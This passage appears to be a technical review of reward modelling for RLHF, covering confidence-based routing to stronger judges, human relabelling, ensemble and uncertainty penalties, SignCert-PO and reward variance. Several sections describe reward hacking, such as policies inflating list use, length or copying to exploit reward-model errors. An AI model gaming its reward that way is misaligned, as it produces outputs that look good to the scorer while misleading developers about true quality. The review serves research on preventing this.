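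The difference matters because people tend to pick the most permissive threshold that passes. When Li and colleagues simulated the choice many times, the simple rule lost more than two points on new pairs in 40% to 50% of cases, however many labels it used. The cautious rule lost that much in about 5% of cases with 96 labels, and in 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

Separate thresholds for different tasks help because the same level of confidence can be more reliable on one task than another. Li and colleagues accepted the ranking from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model, if its two rewards differed by at least 4, and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. They chose this threshold using 96 pairs, two-thirds of them from RewardBench. The combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on new RewardBench pairs, but 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench's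 harder pairs.

With JEV as the first stage and a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31% of 1,610 held-out pairs to GPT-6. It scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%. A combination can beat both of its parts when they make different mistakes. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, with thresholds from the cautious rule, the system matched GPT-6's 90.2% but sent it 74% of the pairs, which reduced the saving to a quarter of the cost.

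Two other studies found little benefit from choosing the pairs by confidence. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a weaker first stage that agreed with the strong judge on only 34% to 66% of items. To keep 97% of the strong judge's accuracy, it had to send that judge 92% to 100% of the items, and random selection at the same rate did about as well. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used JEV to check claims against retrieved documents. Routing by confidence beat random routing at all six budgets, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but only one of these gains was statistically significant. Without a random control, a study can't show how much of the gain comes from the confidence signal and how much from calling a better judge.

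### One model that reasons only when needed

A single generative model can serve as both the initial judge and the stronger one. In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model with 14 billion parameters first answers with one token, "A" or "B". Its confidence is |ln(P(A)/P(B))|, and it writes out a second assessment only if this value is below 5. This threshold is high, equivalent to odds of about 148 to 1, or 99.3% confidence.

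*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes F/S-RM, which also begins with a one-token verdict. It goes on to reason only if the probabilities of "A" and "B" are close and too much probability goes to other tokens. The threshold for each measure is its average over the training pairs that the model ranked correctly. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with CAMEL.

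| Model | Benchmark | One token (%) | Reasons when unsure (%) | Always reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | RewardBench | 90.5 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| CAMEL | RM-Bench | 74.8 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| CAMEL | JudgeBench | 65.2 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| F/S-RM | RewardBench | 87.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| F/S-RM | RM-Bench | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| F/S-RM | JudgeBench | 65.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 |

Xu and colleagues' router scored at best 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench. F/S-RM beats both results without an outside judge. This doesn't show that F/S-RM has a better confidence signal, because it starts from a newer base model and reasons through 61% of the pairs, while the router sent at most 44% to its judge. Across the three benchmarks, F/S-RM answered 39% of pairs with one token but generated only 22.5% fewer tokens, because those pairs needed less reasoning than the rest.

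Of the 5,687 verdicts it accepted without reasoning, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them. Both modes got the other 150 wrong, so no routing threshold could fix those. On RewardBench, reasoning about every pair corrected 11.2% of the one-token verdicts but also changed 6.7% from right to wrong.

*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses agreement between answers instead of token probabilities. The model produces five quick answers in parallel and reasons at length if their consistency is below 0.8. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) covers the different problem of choosing among several reward models during training. One system it describes, LASER, learns from experience which reward model to use for each batch.

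### Sending pairs to people

Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their labels to the reward model's training data. Annotators are too slow to label pairs during a training step, so this suits the period between rounds of training. The new labels would cover responses from the current policy, which the original data lacks.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method for labelling a fixed dataset. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. It automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends the next group in the sorted order to people for labelling. The reward model trains again on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the pairs where it agreed most with GPT-4o. The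 process then repeats.

On HH-RLHF, adding human labels for 6% of the data, about 9,700 pairs, raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On a set of Reddit summaries, adding human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. DPO policies trained on the resulting labels beat a supervised model in 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on the summaries, while policies trained on full human labels won 55.7% and 60.2%.

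The "human" answers in these experiments came from the existing datasets, with some labels reversed. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The reversals improved DPO policies, so many were probably corrections. But they also made the answers easier for a reward model to predict, and real annotators would disagree with one another more often.

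The results are also weaker evidence for the value of choosing pairs than they seem. Replacing the same number of GPT-4o's labels, picked at random, with human labels barely improved accuracy, but that comparison left out the repetition and filtering. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. With the same targeted labelling but no repetition or filtering, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Developers who add a few thousand human labels to a large machine-labelled dataset therefore need to decide how much weight to give the human labels and which machine labels to drop, as well as which pairs people should see.

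## Training a language model against an uncertain reward

Even with routing, the reward model supplies most of the rewards in policy training, and some of them are badly wrong. These errors don't average out, because optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Each reward can be treated as the response's true quality plus an error. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A response picked at random has an average error of zero, but the highest-scoring one has an average error of 1.77. With 100 responses, that average rises to 2.51. If true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5 points above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 1.25 points above the mean.

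In this case, choosing from more responses still improves quality, but only by half as much as it appears to. Quality can fall when the reward model overrates a few responses by much more than any real difference in quality between responses. A larger sample is more likely to include one of these overrated responses, which is then chosen.

Policy-gradient training compounds the reward model's errors. When the reward model overrates a response, the response's advantage is too high, so training can make it more probable when it should become less probable. The policy then writes more responses like it. In summarisation experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models trained on the same data increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Developers can treat growing disagreement as a warning sign and include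 a measure of it in the reward.

### Two ways to discount an uncertain reward

One way is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the average reward r̄. With an ensemble, the uncertainty can be the standard deviation s of the members' scores:

penalised reward = r̄(x, y) − k · s(x, y)

The other is to use the lowest score that any member gives:

worst-case reward = min over members j of rⱼ(x, y)

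The table applies both of them to four responses scored by three reward models. It assumes that the models share a zero point. Response C is polished but doesn't answer the question, and one model overrates it badly. Response D is the best, but its format is unfamiliar.

| Response | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Penalised, k = 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
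| B, adequate | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C, off the point | −0.5 | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.20 | −0.36 | 0.20 |
| D, excellent but unusual | 1.5 | 0.7, 1.9, 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The first model alone selects C, and so does the average of all three. The penalised and worst-case rewards both select A, which is much better than C but not as good as D. The models also disagree about D, so it loses reward for being unfamiliar. A penalty with k between about 0.12 and 0.17 would select D, but a developer who doesn't know the true qualities can't find that range.

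In policy-gradient training, a penalty matters only if it differs between responses to the same prompt, because a constant cancels out of the advantages.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary that can shift the distribution of possible rewards downwards but pays for every departure from the original. The resulting reward is

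−β ln[average over members of exp(−rⱼ/β)]

where a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

That last version can be harsher than the worst case when the rewards aren't normal. For response C with β = 1, the full formula gives 0.67, while the normal version gives −0.02, below all three members' scores. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as the default β, although they allow the two values to differ. With a typical weight of 0.01, this default would multiply the variance by 50. They calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, and such a large multiplier would magnify that error. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether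 the default trains better policies.

### What the early ensemble studies found

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. The researchers trained five small proxy reward models on its choices, changing only the random seed, and used them to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. In one version they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

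In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models achieved a higher final gold score than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's plain average still caused the gold score to drop when the labels were noisy. Using the worst-case rule or a variance penalty prevented a drop with either kind of label.

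Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy closer to responses the members agreed on.

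Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five pretrained separately. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' results, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

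The plain average usually did as well as the more cautious rules, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. These results differ from the earlier study's, perhaps because the two studies defined quality differently. If a gold model gives lists higher scores, lists count as good responses by definition. When people supply the labels, however, every member of an ensemble can learn the same false cue.

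In several of these experiments, the policy learned habits that every reward model in the ensemble rewarded, so disagreement among the models did not reveal the problem. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the training data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but did not eliminate it.

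### PURM's penalty

An uncertainty penalty can be computed without an ensemble. PURM measures uncertainty as the overlap between responses' reward distributions. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, subtracting 10 times this overlap from the predicted mean reward. At intervals during training, GPT-4o-mini compared the Qwen model's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Highest win rate (%) | Training step of the peak |
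|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1 | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, average | 47.0 | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, lowest score | 50.3 | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 47.8 | 896 |
| PURM with penalty | 54.7 | 960 |

The policy started at 14.6%, so most of the improvement occurred whichever reward was used. With PURM's penalty, the peak was 5.6 points higher than with the single model and came 50% later. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the ordinary reward model. With a penalty weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

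It is less clear that the gain came from avoiding uncertain responses. PURM's overlap is low for any response with an unusually high reward, even a mistaken one. A mistaken response with an overlap of 0.04 would lose only 0.4 points, while a response with an overlap near 1 would lose almost 10, so the penalty can increase the mistaken response's advantage. Penalising the predicted standard deviation directly would avoid this, but it gave worse results in Sun and colleagues' tests.

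### Discounting fragile advantages

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether an update makes a response more or less probable. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward head's weights would have to move to reverse that sign. For a linear head, the distance is

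Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the advantage, h is the response's hidden state and h̄ is the average hidden state of all the responses to that prompt. The method then replaces A with A(1 − ε/Δ), which moves the advantage towards zero by ε‖h − h̄‖, and past zero if A is small enough.

If ε is 0.1, an advantage of 0.9 falls to 0.6 when the response's hidden state is 3 units from the group's average. An advantage of 0.3 with a hidden state 6 units away becomes −0.3, so the update discourages the response. SignCert-PO sets ε in each batch to reverse the sign of a chosen share of the advantages, which was 40% in one set of experiments. It uses distance from the group's average as its measure of uncertainty. Unlike a Bayesian linear head, it does not account for which directions the training data covers, so it needs neither that data nor a second reward model.

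Ono and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference answers, as judged by a stronger model instead of people.

| Task and policy | Before training (%) | No safeguard (%) | Ensemble with variance penalty (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
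| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, BSPO, which changes how the reward model trains, reached 78.3%. The ensemble did worse than no safeguard on all four summarisation tests, and it left the smallest policy worse than before training. Its three members were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but larger members didn't help the smallest policy either.

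For that policy, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% without a safeguard and stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. Even at its best point, the run without a safeguard had a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO's final policy, so stopping early wouldn't have been enough. But when the KL penalty's weight was only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

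The advantage over using no safeguard was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter summariser, at 1.3 points. The researchers chose every method's settings by the stronger model's win rates, a measure of true quality that developers usually lack. Some of the results for competing methods came from a single training run.

Two other methods build uncertainty into the reward model itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses calibrated uncertainty to reweight advantages. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reward into sparse factors to suppress biases such as length. Both papers report less reward hacking.

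None of these uncertainty estimates reliably reveals a habit that the reward model scores highly and with low uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents Dynalize, which looks for such habits during training and has a judge penalise them in every new response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same habits didn't prevent hacking, and raised its test accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

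### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Reward models with higher benchmark scores are usually better at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores gave larger best-of-n gains in maths and code.

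The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, which had an average score of 54.1 before this training. The table shows some of the results. Its two score columns use different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
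|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very inaccurate reward models trained poor policies, but above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50%, more accurate reward models did not train better policies. Nine reward models with a Tulu base and familiar training prompts scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between reward model and policy scores was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so any decline later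 in training would not show, and a more accurate reward model might still have allowed training to continue safely for longer.

The most accurate reward model in the table was the best at selecting responses but barely improved the policy. Its base model and the policy's were different descendants of Llama 3.1. Reward models trained only on Skywork preferences also did worse in PPO than their accuracy would suggest, probably because the prompts came from Tulu. The same mismatch between accuracy and policy improvement appeared with the original RewardBench and RM-Bench, so it isn't specific to one test.

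Other studies also find that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), more accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but models with similar accuracy could give very different ones, and the link was stronger for best-of-n than for PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its benchmark of individual users' preferences had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14.

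### Reward variance

Accuracy can mislead partly because it ignores the size of reward differences, which policy-gradient updates depend on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, or how much rewards vary among the responses that the policy is likely to write to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses.

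If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives likely responses rewards of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, their advantages are tiny and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it, however small the gaps.

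In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and used another reward model to define true quality. They trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and the policy's own responses. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but had artificially small gaps between rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a constant also changes their variance, so the researchers first put the reward models on a common scale.

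| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. A measure that combined variance with both kinds of accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

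These correlations come from only five ordinary reward models and one artificial one. Among the ordinary models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's responses, so only the artificial model separates the effect of variance from that of accuracy. High variance also isn't enough to ensure better responses. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in that model's own reward, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because errors have more time to cause overoptimisation.

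Which public reward model worked best also depended on the starting policy, since a reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well and another's poorly. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' tests trained the Tulu policy badly.

Before a long training run, a developer can therefore sample several responses per prompt from the policy, label a few hundred pairs, and measure the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its rewards on them. A short trial run, with outputs judged by people or by a model that played no part in the reward, tests the policy and reward model together. If a public reward model scores highest on benchmarks but was trained from a different base model than the policy, Malik and colleagues recommend applying its training recipe to the policy's base model instead of using the finished reward model.
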